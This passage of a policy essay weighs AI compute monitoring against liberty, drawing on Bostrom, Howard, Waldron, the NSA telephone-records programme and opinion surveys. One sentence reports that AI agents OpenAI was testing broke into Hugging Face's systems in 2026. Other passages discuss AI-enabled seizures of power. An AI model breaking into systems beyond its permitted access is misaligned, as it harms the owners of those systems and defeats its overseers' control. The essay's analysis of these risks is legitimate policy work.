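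He would accept even that to prevent an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell far short of showing one. His argument is much weaker against a pause of a few years, which could end before home computers were powerful enough to matter, at least if the dangerous abilities need far more computing than the draft's limits allow. But the argument is a serious objection to Scher and colleagues' treaty, which may have to last for decades.

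*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that a powerful global government would probably raise the risk of ruin. It also points out that statistics can't show whether Bostrom's urn of possible inventions contains a black ball (one that would destroy civilisation) until someone draws it or the urn is empty. That is true, but it doesn't favour either side, because neither the lack of a catastrophe so far nor Bostrom's story can show whether surveillance is necessary.

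### Who would control the permitted AI

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) describes a more ordinary way for power to become concentrated. If governments license a few companies to build powerful models, the public can use those models only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the companies have the full models, which can do much more. The companies can also use their models to build better ones, so the gap grows. People who want power will then try to join those companies or the licensing agency, or steal the models. Howard thinks the agency itself could become the most powerful group in the world.

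This objection is stronger against licensing than against a cap that applies to everyone, because a company can't gain a growing lead if none may train a more capable model. But the draft treaty allows exceptions to its cap, and whoever grants them would have some of the power that Howard fears.

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He suggests protecting dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, and requiring people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model is harmless because it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. That was easier to believe in 2023, before AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the break-in that August. Howard could answer that a test with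 access to other computers already counts as use. But then a government that regulates use would have to monitor development too, because it would need to know what happens inside laboratories before a model's release.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, argues in the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that a worldwide ban would fail because no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. He also warns, in the collected posts *Articles by Adam Thierer*, that policymakers are replacing a hypothetical risk from AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computing and science. These objections weaken each other a little, because a treaty that nobody signs can't impose control worldwide. Both could still hold if each government fails to restrain the others but keeps the monitoring equipment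 it built at home, leaving its citizens under surveillance with little added safety.

Some critics disagree with Bostrom mainly about what is at stake. Robin Hanson, an economist who discussed Bostrom's idea in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks there is a low chance that AI will kill all humans soon. He would also see great value in a successful civilisation of AIs, even one without people. Most people probably don't share that second view, but anyone who does has less to gain from restricting AI and so has reason to accept less surveillance.

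### Unrestricted AI can help a tyrant too

The critics' comparison of an AI-restricted society with a free one may be unfair, because advanced AI could itself make a free society hard to preserve. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, for a population of about 16 million, and still could not listen to everybody. AI removes that limit, since software can read every message at little cost. The low cost of monitoring by software also makes Bostrom's freedom tag affordable.

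A dictator also needs soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. In 1989, some of the East German forces facing protesters in Leipzig held back. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might obey whoever controlled the systems. They could also ease the succession problem Caplan describes, because a ruler could leave behind an AI that enforced his wishes after his death.

*Tom Davidson's Shortform* considers how the first country with superintelligence might dominate all the others. Davidson suggests that middle-sized countries should demand a slowdown if they see the United States heading that way, but he calls a pause a stopgap and thinks the United States might refuse one. He also wants the developers to build the superintelligence to refuse orders to crush other countries. If that worked, it would protect people from one kind of tyranny without anyone inspecting their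 computers, although other countries would need some way to check it.

How much this reply supports the case for compute monitoring depends on which AI a tyrant would need. Existing models can already read text and sort video, and the draft treaty would leave them in use, so a cap on training would do little against mass surveillance. It could do more against a seizure of power that required AI soldiers or a superintelligent strategist, because nobody has built those yet. A cap with exceptions for governments might make such a seizure easier, since officials would have models that nobody else could train.

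### Whether liberty and security trade off

People usually describe the choice as a trade-off between freedom and safety. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend this view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They accept that a badly run government can sometimes improve security without reducing anyone's liberty. But they think governments usually take such opportunities, and after that each further gain in security requires giving up some liberty. A sensible government stops when the next gain is no longer worth the liberty lost. They add that judges know less about threats than officials do and should usually defer to them in an emergency.

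In *Security and Liberty* (2003), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the image of a balance between the two, because the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. After the attacks of September 2001, most Americans gave up very little, while the government detained hundreds of immigrants, mostly from Muslim countries. If the majority becomes safer because a minority loses its rights, it is misleading to say that the majority has made a sacrifice. Waldron also observed that the loss of liberty is certain while the gain in safety is often a guess, and that a state that gains power over its citizens may itself threaten their security.

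Compute monitoring fits his description fairly well. Most people own no AI chips and would get the same protection as everyone else while giving up almost nothing. The burden falls on people like the doctoral student who drops her project, and on foreign customers who have no vote on American rules.

A defender of trade-offs can reply that taxes also fall unequally, and that a government can compensate the losers, for example by paying researchers to change fields. That would make up for lost income, but it is harder to say what payment would make up for living under observation, or for an idea that a mathematician may never publish.

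Waldron asks for some reason to believe that a particular loss of freedom will bring a particular gain in safety. He does not ask for proof, and if governments had to wait for proof that a rule prevents extinction, they would never adopt one in time. Inspections at the largest data centres meet his standard, since nobody can currently train a leading model elsewhere. A register of gaming computers would not meet it today, though it might if training became a thousand times cheaper.

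Governments have probably also not used all the ways to improve security with little loss of freedom, although Posner and Vermeule assume they have. Howard wants to secure DNA printers, and Bostrom recommends tracking dangerous biological materials and checking who buys them. Such measures would make a biological attack harder, whether or not the attacker used AI, and would affect far fewer people than a search for hidden chips. They would do little against an AI that pursued its own goals.

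### A break-even test

The disagreement becomes clearer if we write it as a formula. A monitoring regime is worth having if

Δ*p* × *V* > *q* × *L* + *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much the regime lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *V* is the loss the catastrophe would cause. The regime also raises the chance of lasting tyranny by *q*, and *L* is the loss the tyranny would cause. *C* is the ordinary loss of liberty and research that occurs even if neither catastrophe nor tyranny does, including medicines delayed because someone could not train a model.

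Suppose that the regime lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, that lasting tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, and that the ordinary cost is 0.2% of *V*. Dividing everything by *V* gives

0.02 > 0.5*q* + 0.002

so *q* has to stay below 3.6%. These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and reasonable people could choose numbers ten times larger or smaller. The table shows what happens to the limit when one input changes and the others stay the same.

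| Change | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe falls by 1 point instead of 2 | 1.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe falls by only 0.2 points | 0 |
| Tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe | 1.8% |
| Tyranny is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe | 18% |
| Ordinary cost is 1% of *V* | 2% |

Somebody who thinks *q* is 2.5% should accept the regime in the first row, but she should reject it if she thinks it half as effective, if she considers tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, or if the ordinary cost is 1%. The regime would also pass if it raised Caplan's 5% by half, making *q* 2.5%, but fail if it doubled his figure, making *q* 5%, and no historian or political scientist can reliably tell which it would do.

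The ratio of *L* to *V* depends more on values than on facts. Extinction is permanent, but a tyranny might end, even if it lasted a thousand years. People who care mostly about distant generations may therefore consider tyranny much less bad than extinction. People who expect the tyranny never to end, or who consider a life without freedom hardly worth living, may put *L* close to *V*. Hanson's view that AIs could be worthy successors changes *V* instead. If a world of AIs kept half the value of ours, the left side of the formula would halve, and the limit on *q* would fall to 1.6%.

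Δ*p* is the chance that a catastrophe would otherwise happen multiplied by the share of catastrophes that the regime would prevent. If the chance is 10% and the regime prevents one catastrophe in five, Δ*p* is the 2 percentage points in the example. For someone who puts the chance at 1%, Δ*p* can't exceed 1 point even if the regime is perfect. A regime that the most dangerous people can evade may prevent very little, however likely a catastrophe is.

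*q* should be the net change in the chance of tyranny, counting the risk that someone uses unrestricted AI to seize power. If a monitoring regime creates a 4% chance of tyranny but removes a 3% chance that somebody would otherwise have seized power with AI, then *q* is only 1%. If monitoring removes more risk than it creates, *q* is negative, and the fear of tyranny becomes a reason to monitor.

We should also apply the test to each part of a regime, because the whole can pass even when one part fails. Suppose reporting and tracking lower the danger by 1.5 percentage points, with *q* at 0.2% and *C* at 0.1% of *V*. Adding inspections and research bans lowers the danger by another 0.5 points, but raises *q* by 1 point and *C* by another 0.1% of *V*. The whole package passes, with a gain of 2% of *V* against a cost of 0.8%, but the inspections and bans fail on their own, with a gain of 0.5%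 against a cost of 0.6%. Supporters can object that the parts depend on each other, since a cap on training does little if nobody can check compliance. That may be right, but they should have to show it for each part.

Waldron's first criticism still applies, because the formula adds up everyone's losses. If an ordinary loss equal to 0.2% of everyone's welfare fell entirely on 1% of the population, each of those people would lose a fifth of their welfare. A regime could pass the test and still treat them unjustly. The formula also gives odd results when the reduction in danger is tiny. If *V* is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion reduction seems to justify a great deal of surveillance, and somebody can always imagine a danger that large.

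### What the bulk telephone records achieved

We have a record of American telephone surveillance to put into the formula, but none of an AI-restricted society. From 2006, a secret court used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to order phone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) records of a huge number of calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency kept them for five years. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

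Officials at first credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, but most of these turned out to involve a programme other than the collection of telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

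Three of the five members recommended ending the programme. The other two thought the majority had undervalued it, partly because its records could quickly show that a foreign plot had no connections inside the United States.

Seven years without a success is good evidence against a large benefit, but weaker evidence against a rare one. If the records could stop one plot every two years on average, the chance of stopping none in seven years would be about 3%. At one plot every ten years, it would be about 50%. AI catastrophes would presumably be rare too, so a monitoring agency could go for decades without a success and still claim to be necessary. It would be better to test the agency directly by secretly running harmless but forbidden training jobs and counting how many the inspectors find, which would be harder to do with terrorist plots.

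The evidence on misuse of the National Security Agency's phone records is mixed. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government told the secret court overseeing the program that the agency had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that officials had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the system "has never functioned effectively". For several months the agency needed the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies.

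Yet the oversight board found no sign of bad faith. The violations seem to have come mostly from a complicated system that nobody fully understood. The NSA's inspector general did report 12 cases of deliberate misuse across the agency's foreign surveillance since 2003, several by employees who spied on lovers or spouses. That is a small number for such a large agency, though it includes only the cases the agency discovered.

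The programme had a Δ*p* close to zero and a real *C*, so it failed even ignoring any risk of tyranny. It is weaker evidence about *q*. The United States did not become a dictatorship, but most people would have expected that outcome even if a single programme slightly raised the risk. Surveillance can also shrink, at least when it is expensive and doesn't work. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, where the agency could request them. The replacement cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI unique information only twice, and the agency shut it down in 2019.

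### How a monitoring power acquires new uses

Function creep often starts with a reasonable request, which makes it hard to keep a promise to use data for only one purpose. In 2020 Singapore introduced an app and a wearable device to trace contacts during the Covid-19 pandemic, and ministers assured the public that the data would be used only for that. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could use the data in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case, a use few people would oppose. After complaints, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

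The Patriot Act, which its supporters presented as a law against terrorism, is another example. It allowed police to search a home and delay telling the owner. Of 3,970 requests for such searches in the year to September 2010, 3,034 concerned drugs and 37 concerned terrorism. This was legal because the act had never limited these searches to terrorism.

An agency that monitored AI chips would receive requests to use its data for other purposes. Tax officials might want to find people who mine cryptocurrency, since mining also has a recognisable pattern of power use. Publishers might ask which companies had trained models on their books. A government embarrassed by a leak could ask which servers had translated the documents. Once the equipment is in place, each new use costs very little, so officials will weigh its benefit against that small added cost without reconsidering whether the whole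 system is worthwhile.

Posner and Vermeule doubt that emergency powers only ever grow, and point out that governments have often restored liberties after wars. The end of the telephone programme supports their view. Unlike the end of a war, though, the end of the danger from AI would have no recognisable date.

### What each safeguard changes

Bostrom hopes safeguards could make a surveillance system effective for its official purpose and hard to use for anything else. Methods that reveal only whether an owner complied would lower *C* directly. Legal and political safeguards mostly lower *q*, and some also lower Δ*p*.

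Warrants lower both *C* and *q*, because an official needs a reason that a judge accepts before inspecting. They are less suited to random inspections, which involve no suspicion. The US Supreme Court partly solved this problem in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), which required warrants for routine housing inspections but allowed judges to approve them for a whole area under reasonable standards. A similar warrant could cover all data centres above a certain size. Waiting for a warrant would barely affect Δ*p* at those sites, since nobody can hide 20,000 chips overnight, but it might matter for a cluster small enough to move in a van.

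A judge's approval offers little protection if the judge hears only one side. The secret court renewed the telephone orders about every 90 days, more than 30 times before the leak, without publicly explaining why they were legal. Having an advocate argue against the government in each case would improve the process at little expense. In 2015, Congress introduced outside advocates for important cases in that court.

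Expiry dates limit how long *q* can build up. Suppose each year of the regime adds a 0.2% chance of lasting tyranny. After *n* years, the added chance is

1 − 0.998ⁿ

or about 2% after ten years and 5.8% after thirty. If the benefit stayed at 2 points, the regime in the example would stop being worthwhile after about 18 years. A longer regime might also prevent more catastrophes, so this shows only why the length matters. The telephone programme is a fair test of expiry dates. Congress renewed Section 215 several times while most citizens knew nothing about the bulk collection, then used the 2015 deadline to end it once they did. A date on its own also leaves the equipment in place, so the law should require officials to remove it and delete the data.

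Under split control, several independent bodies must agree before anyone can search the records or switch off a chip. If each of three bodies had an independent 10% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, the chance of his controlling all three would be only 0.1%. But if one president could replace the heads of all three, the chance would be close to 10% again. Split control can also lower Δ*p*, because any body that can block abuse can also block a justified inspection. The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty have this drawback.

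Public reporting is unusual because it can improve almost every term. If an agency publishes its number of inspections, false alarms and confirmed violations, misuse becomes easier to notice, and legislators get some evidence about Δ*p* and can drop the parts of the monitoring that don't work. Reports that described detection methods might help violators, but totals rarely would. False reports are a bigger worry. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Some committee members knew this was untrue but could not say so in public.

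Courts can reduce *C* for the people an inspector wrongs, by ordering compensation or the return of their chips. They can also reduce *q* by striking down a programme, but they are slow. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection, nine years after the secret court first approved it. People also have trouble suing over surveillance they can't prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to another programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. A duty to notify owners after an inspection would solve part of this problem, but the hospital's patients would need notice too.

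All of these safeguards depend on a government that respects them, so they are weakest in the situation that *q* is about. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that had examined the telephone records, leaving it with too few members to take official action. Citizens deciding whether to trust an overseer of AI chips might reasonably ask how easily a future president could do the same to it.

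## What citizens say when asked to choose

Most people tell pollsters they want AI regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 American adults questioned in June and July 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the pollsters didn't mention anything people might have to give up in return, and it is easy to favour safety when you give up nothing for it. In a few surveys, respondents did have to give something up, so it matters what that was.

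### An experiment in seven countries

The largest of these studies is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using a conjoint experiment. In this method, people choose between whole packages instead of giving an opinion on one feature at a time. Here the packages were proposals for regulating AI, which differed in three ways:

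- the purpose was either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI;
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules;
- the rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

A computer combined these features at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and picked one from each pair. Since the other features varied at random, their influence roughly cancels out over thousands of choices. The effect of the safety purpose is then

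*P*(chosen | safety) − *P*(chosen | innovation)

where each *P* is the share of proposals with that purpose that people picked. The shares were about 56% and 44%, which gives a preference for safety of 12 percentage points. This was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over firms or for international over national rules.

The 12 points slightly understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, we can infer from the numbers that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time and the innovation proposal about 39% of the time.

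The table shows the results by country in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks results too small to distinguish from zero.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
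| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI needs regulation, but they hardly preferred safety to innovation, and they wanted national rules. Americans did prefer safety, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. These are the two countries that would have to enforce the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and neither public showed much enthusiasm for international rules as such. (People in China may also be careful about what they tell a pollster about their government.)

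People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, had the strongest preference for safety. Left-right ideology made little difference. Trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated, but people who trusted their government were more inclined to let the government, rather than technology firms, write the rules. Preference for safety was about 8 points lower among well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers than among people with none of these advantages.

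It is less clear what respondents meant by safety. The introduction to the policing questions mentioned privacy violations as a worry about AI, so someone who chose "people's safety against AI harms" may have been trying to protect their privacy. Compute monitoring would involve giving up some privacy for safety, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that person would accept this.

### Wanting oversight without trusting an overseer

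*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. Respondents rated, on a scale up to 10, how important it was that "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit, monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. About 78% answered 6 or more, and 48% answered 10.

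They then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an actual arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

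Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. That may be right for many respondents, but someone who distrusted every organisation on the list would have had to tick the same box. A well-designed agency might win over undecided respondents, but those who distrust all the candidates may resist any of them. The first question also made agreement easier by assuming that the overseer would be responsible.

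Another poll suggests that distrust is at least part of the explanation. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a Morning Consult poll commissioned by the technology think tank ITIF, found no institution that a majority trusted to make decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board was trusted most, at 22%. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and a quarter of respondents weren't sure.

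Of these surveys, the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closest to covering the inspection of computations. In February 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland asked 3,610 registered American voters about an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to monitor and inspect large AI projects. The proposal was supported by 77% of respondents, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

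The Maryland researchers had also given people a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that international agencies may abuse their power. So people can still support inspections after hearing a general warning about abuse of power. But the voters were judging inspections of large AI projects, which few of them would ever run, while the draft treaty would also send inspectors to a hospital with 32 chips.

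### What most surveys ask people to give up

Most surveys that mention a downside of AI safety describe it as slower progress. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

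*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China. Most voters in an earlier Change Research survey wanted to keep that lead, so voters weren't indifferent to losing it.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns on AI policy, so it has an interest in finding support for regulation. It does publish its full question wording, and its results resemble Gallup's. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on 1,007 likely American voters, whom it surveyed on 10 and 11 June and asked to choose between pairs of policies:

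| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Most voters would accept a ban if the alternative were no regulation, but far fewer want one when they can have standards instead. Similarly, 57% wanted to keep out a local data centre if the alternative was to have it without any AI rules, but only 38% did if it came with safety rules and help for workers. A poll on the Sanders and Casar bill could therefore find a majority for or against it, depending on the alternative offered.

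Wording can also hide a disagreement. In the same survey, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question didn't explain how the switch would work. It could be a way to cut power to a data centre, which hardly anyone would object to, or a way to disable chips remotely, which Nvidia has called a bad idea. Voters who agreed with the statement might still disagree strongly about a bill to implement it.

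The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed another 1,023 likely voters on 18 June about laws on AI chips. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60% supported the Chip Security Act and 15% opposed it, with 68% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats in favour. AIPI describes the bill as making exporters add security checks and report signs that chips are going to banned countries or users. The description doesn't mention that an American agency might keep a list of who uses each chip abroad. The bill also exempts chips inside the United States, so almost none of the respondents would have to report anything themselves.

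These questions show that Americans would accept slower development, and perhaps a smaller lead over China, in return for safety. None of them mentions that an inspector might learn what a customer computes, or that a mathematician might not be allowed to publish a better training method. Gallup's question groups "data security" with AI safety, so someone who cares a great deal about her private data would naturally choose the rules, though she might have second thoughts if they let officials look at it.

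### Surveys that mention privacy

A few surveys have measured how people weigh privacy against safety, but none concerns the monitoring of AI chips. In Morning Consult's poll for ITIF on 25 February 2026, 54% of 1,976 American adults said that mass surveillance using AI was too dangerous and violated privacy and civil liberties, while 30% considered it necessary for safety. In the same poll, 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance, but only on specific targets and with a warrant.

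That poll was about surveillance using AI, while compute monitoring is surveillance of the people who build and run AI. Someone could consistently oppose AI surveillance and support compute monitoring, perhaps because they see limits on AI as a way to prevent mass surveillance.

YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult American citizens between 15 and 18 June 2026 and asked whether they would sacrifice more personal privacy if this resulted in less crime and terrorism. Even though the question assumed the sacrifice would work, only 34% said they would make it, while 38% said they wouldn't and 28% weren't sure.

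The gap between Gallup's 80% and YouGov's 34% is a good reason not to read the 80% as support for surveillance. But we can't subtract one from the other to find how much support AI safety rules would lose if people had to give up some privacy. The two surveys covered different people and different dangers, and someone may fear an AI catastrophe much more than crime.

The answers to YouGov also depended on what the government would look at:

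| Information about a US citizen | Always acceptable to monitor | Only during a criminal investigation | Never acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 6% | 58% | 26% |
| Whom they communicate with | 7% | 58% | 21% |
| Photos and files stored online | 6% | 52% | 30% |
| Medical records | 6% | 36% | 45% |

Most people accept that the police may look at private files when investigating a crime. But random inspections of data centres don't start from suspicion, so only the 6% in the first column would clearly approve if the inspections exposed private files. The result for medical records is even worse for a regime that inspects hospitals. An inspection method that reveals only whether the owner complied might avoid most of this opposition, since officials would never see the records. YouGov didn't ask about such methods, and people might not trust the machine to keep their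 records hidden.

A commentary in Civil Beat (2015) argued that public support for surveillance depends largely on who is under suspicion, and YouGov's results support this claim. About 75% of citizens thought it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, and 61% said the same of citizens of hostile countries. The share was 43% for international students, 32% for citizens of allied countries, and 24% for US citizens. Compute monitoring that concentrated on Chinese companies would therefore probably be much more popular in the United States than a register of American chips, regardless of their effects on safety.

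There are also signs of a chilling effect. A quarter of respondents said they had at some point decided not to post or send something because they worried the government might be monitoring it. This figure is rough because it relies on people's memories of their own behavior.

*Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to the right design. This registered conjoint experiment would ask 1,800 people to choose between AI systems for managing traffic, while a control group of 200 would only read a neutral description. The systems differ in how much they speed up traffic, how safe they are and what data they collect, so people would have to decide how much privacy to give up for safer roads. The registry lists the experiment as in development and gives no results.

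Researchers could use the same method to study compute monitoring. The packages could differ in how much they reduce the risk of a catastrophe, who inspects, what inspectors may see, whether the limits reach home computers, and whether some research is illegal. Researchers could estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. They would have to explain the risk to respondents without saying how large it is, since experts disagree about that. The answers would probably depend heavily on the explanation.

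### Fear and trust after September 2001

Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from other times people had to weigh freedom against a danger. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) used a national survey taken shortly after the attacks of September 2001 to study how willing Americans were to trade civil liberties for security. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties.

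People who trusted the government less were less willing to give up liberties, however threatened they felt. Davis and Silver also found that African Americans were much less willing to do so than other Americans. This is not surprising, since the FBI had spied on Martin Luther King and many other civil rights activists within living memory. According to an announcement from Michigan State University, where both worked, people who distrusted their local police were also among the least willing to give up rights.

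This seems to contradict Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI. The wording of the questions probably explains the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, and someone who distrusts the government can easily say yes if she imagines rules for technology companies. Davis and Silver asked people about their own liberties. If a survey on compute monitoring mentioned what the government would learn, I would expect trust to matter a lot.

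More than half of the people Davis and Silver surveyed worried that a biological attack could affect them or their families, but they still defended most civil liberties, and they opposed racial profiling more strongly than the researchers had expected. Their answers about civil liberties in general also poorly predicted their answers about particular measures. They gave up some freedoms more readily than you would expect from their general answers and protected others more firmly. So even if a large majority supported "monitoring AI chips", it might not support a police search for a cluster in someone's basement.

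People also seem to care whether a measure works. Later research on American opinion found that feeling more threatened was associated with more support for counterterrorism policies only among people who thought those policies were effective. Fear of AI may therefore not be enough to win support for compute monitoring. If the public learned that better training methods could bring dangerous models within reach of home computers, some people might want stricter limits, but others might conclude that monitoring was pointless.

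### How quickly support faded

In a 1996 poll, 32% of Americans thought that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. When the Pew Research Center asked in September 2001, days after the attacks, the figure was 55%. By 2011, after ten years without another attack on that scale, it had fallen to 40%, still above the 1996 level.

Trust in political authorities faded faster. The Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that more than 60% of Americans trusted them immediately after the attacks, the highest level since 1966, but only about 30% did by late 2004. *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs* reports a three-wave survey by Davis and Silver that also ran until 2004. The fall in trust may have weakened support for security measures by itself, but fear of another attack was fading at the same time, so the two effects are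 hard to separate.

Covid-19 gives a more recent comparison. Marcella Alsan and colleagues, in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries. Many people were willing to give up some rights to protect public health, and those who worried more about their health were willing to give up more. An increase of one standard deviation in worry, a big but not unusual difference between two people, raised that willingness by about 70% to 80% of the gap between the average American and the average Chinese citizen.

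Alsan and colleagues also found that people with less money or education, members of disadvantaged racial groups, and people who had lived under Communism were less willing to sacrifice rights. The last group seems to have remembered living under a government with few limits on its power. As the pandemic went on, people's willingness to give up rights declined gradually and then levelled off.

AI differs from both cases because the catastrophe that compute monitoring is meant to prevent has not happened. In 2001 and 2020 people could see the victims on television. If an AI system caused a disaster that killed thousands, support for monitoring might rise within days, as it did after September 2001, and a legislature might pass a strict law while people were most afraid. The inspection equipment would already be in the data centres by the time support faded. Without such a disaster, most people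 may never be frightened enough to accept much surveillance, even if the danger is real.

Pandemic restrictions also affected nearly everybody, so people who answered questions about lockdowns were usually thinking of their own freedom. When asked about compute monitoring, someone who owns no AI chips and does no research is deciding mostly about other people's freedom, which makes it easier to say yes.

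### Why a majority does not settle it

The people who would bear the burden of compute monitoring barely appear in these surveys. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Even if all of them were American adults, a representative survey of 2,000 Americans would more likely than not include none of them. The Chip Security Act, which 60% of American voters support, applies only to chips abroad, but American polls don't include foreign chip owners, such as a small cloud company in Lisbon.

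A supporter of monitoring can reply that democracies often let a majority impose burdens on a minority. Pilots need licences although most voters never fly a plane, and pharmacists must keep records that others don't. AI researchers can also expect some benefit from monitoring, because a catastrophe would kill them too. Many owners of large clusters are rich companies with lobbyists, so they hardly need protection from public opinion.

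That is a good argument for reporting and for inspections of the largest data centres. A company that spends $500 million on a training run can afford a lawyer, and the inspectors would have little reason to look at anything else. The argument is weaker when monitoring affects a student who wants to publish a result or a patient whose records are on a hospital's server. Constitutions protect speech and privacy from majorities because a majority may be happy to give up a freedom it doesn't use. Waldron pointed out, writing about the years after 2001, that the people who feel safer are often not the people who lose their rights.

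The surveys also give some reason to listen more carefully to minorities. African Americans after 2001 and people who had lived under Communism were less willing than others to hand power to the state. They probably knew more than most respondents about how surveillance harms the people under it, and that knowledge counts for very little in a population-wide average. They may still have been overcautious, since past abuse doesn't prove that a new agency will behave the same way.

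Majority support gives a legislature permission to act, and a monitoring regime would probably not last without it. But the legislature would still owe the people burdened by the regime an explanation of why a milder rule would not be enough, a way to appeal, and compensation where their loss can be measured. No survey in this field has asked supporters whether they would pay for these measures.
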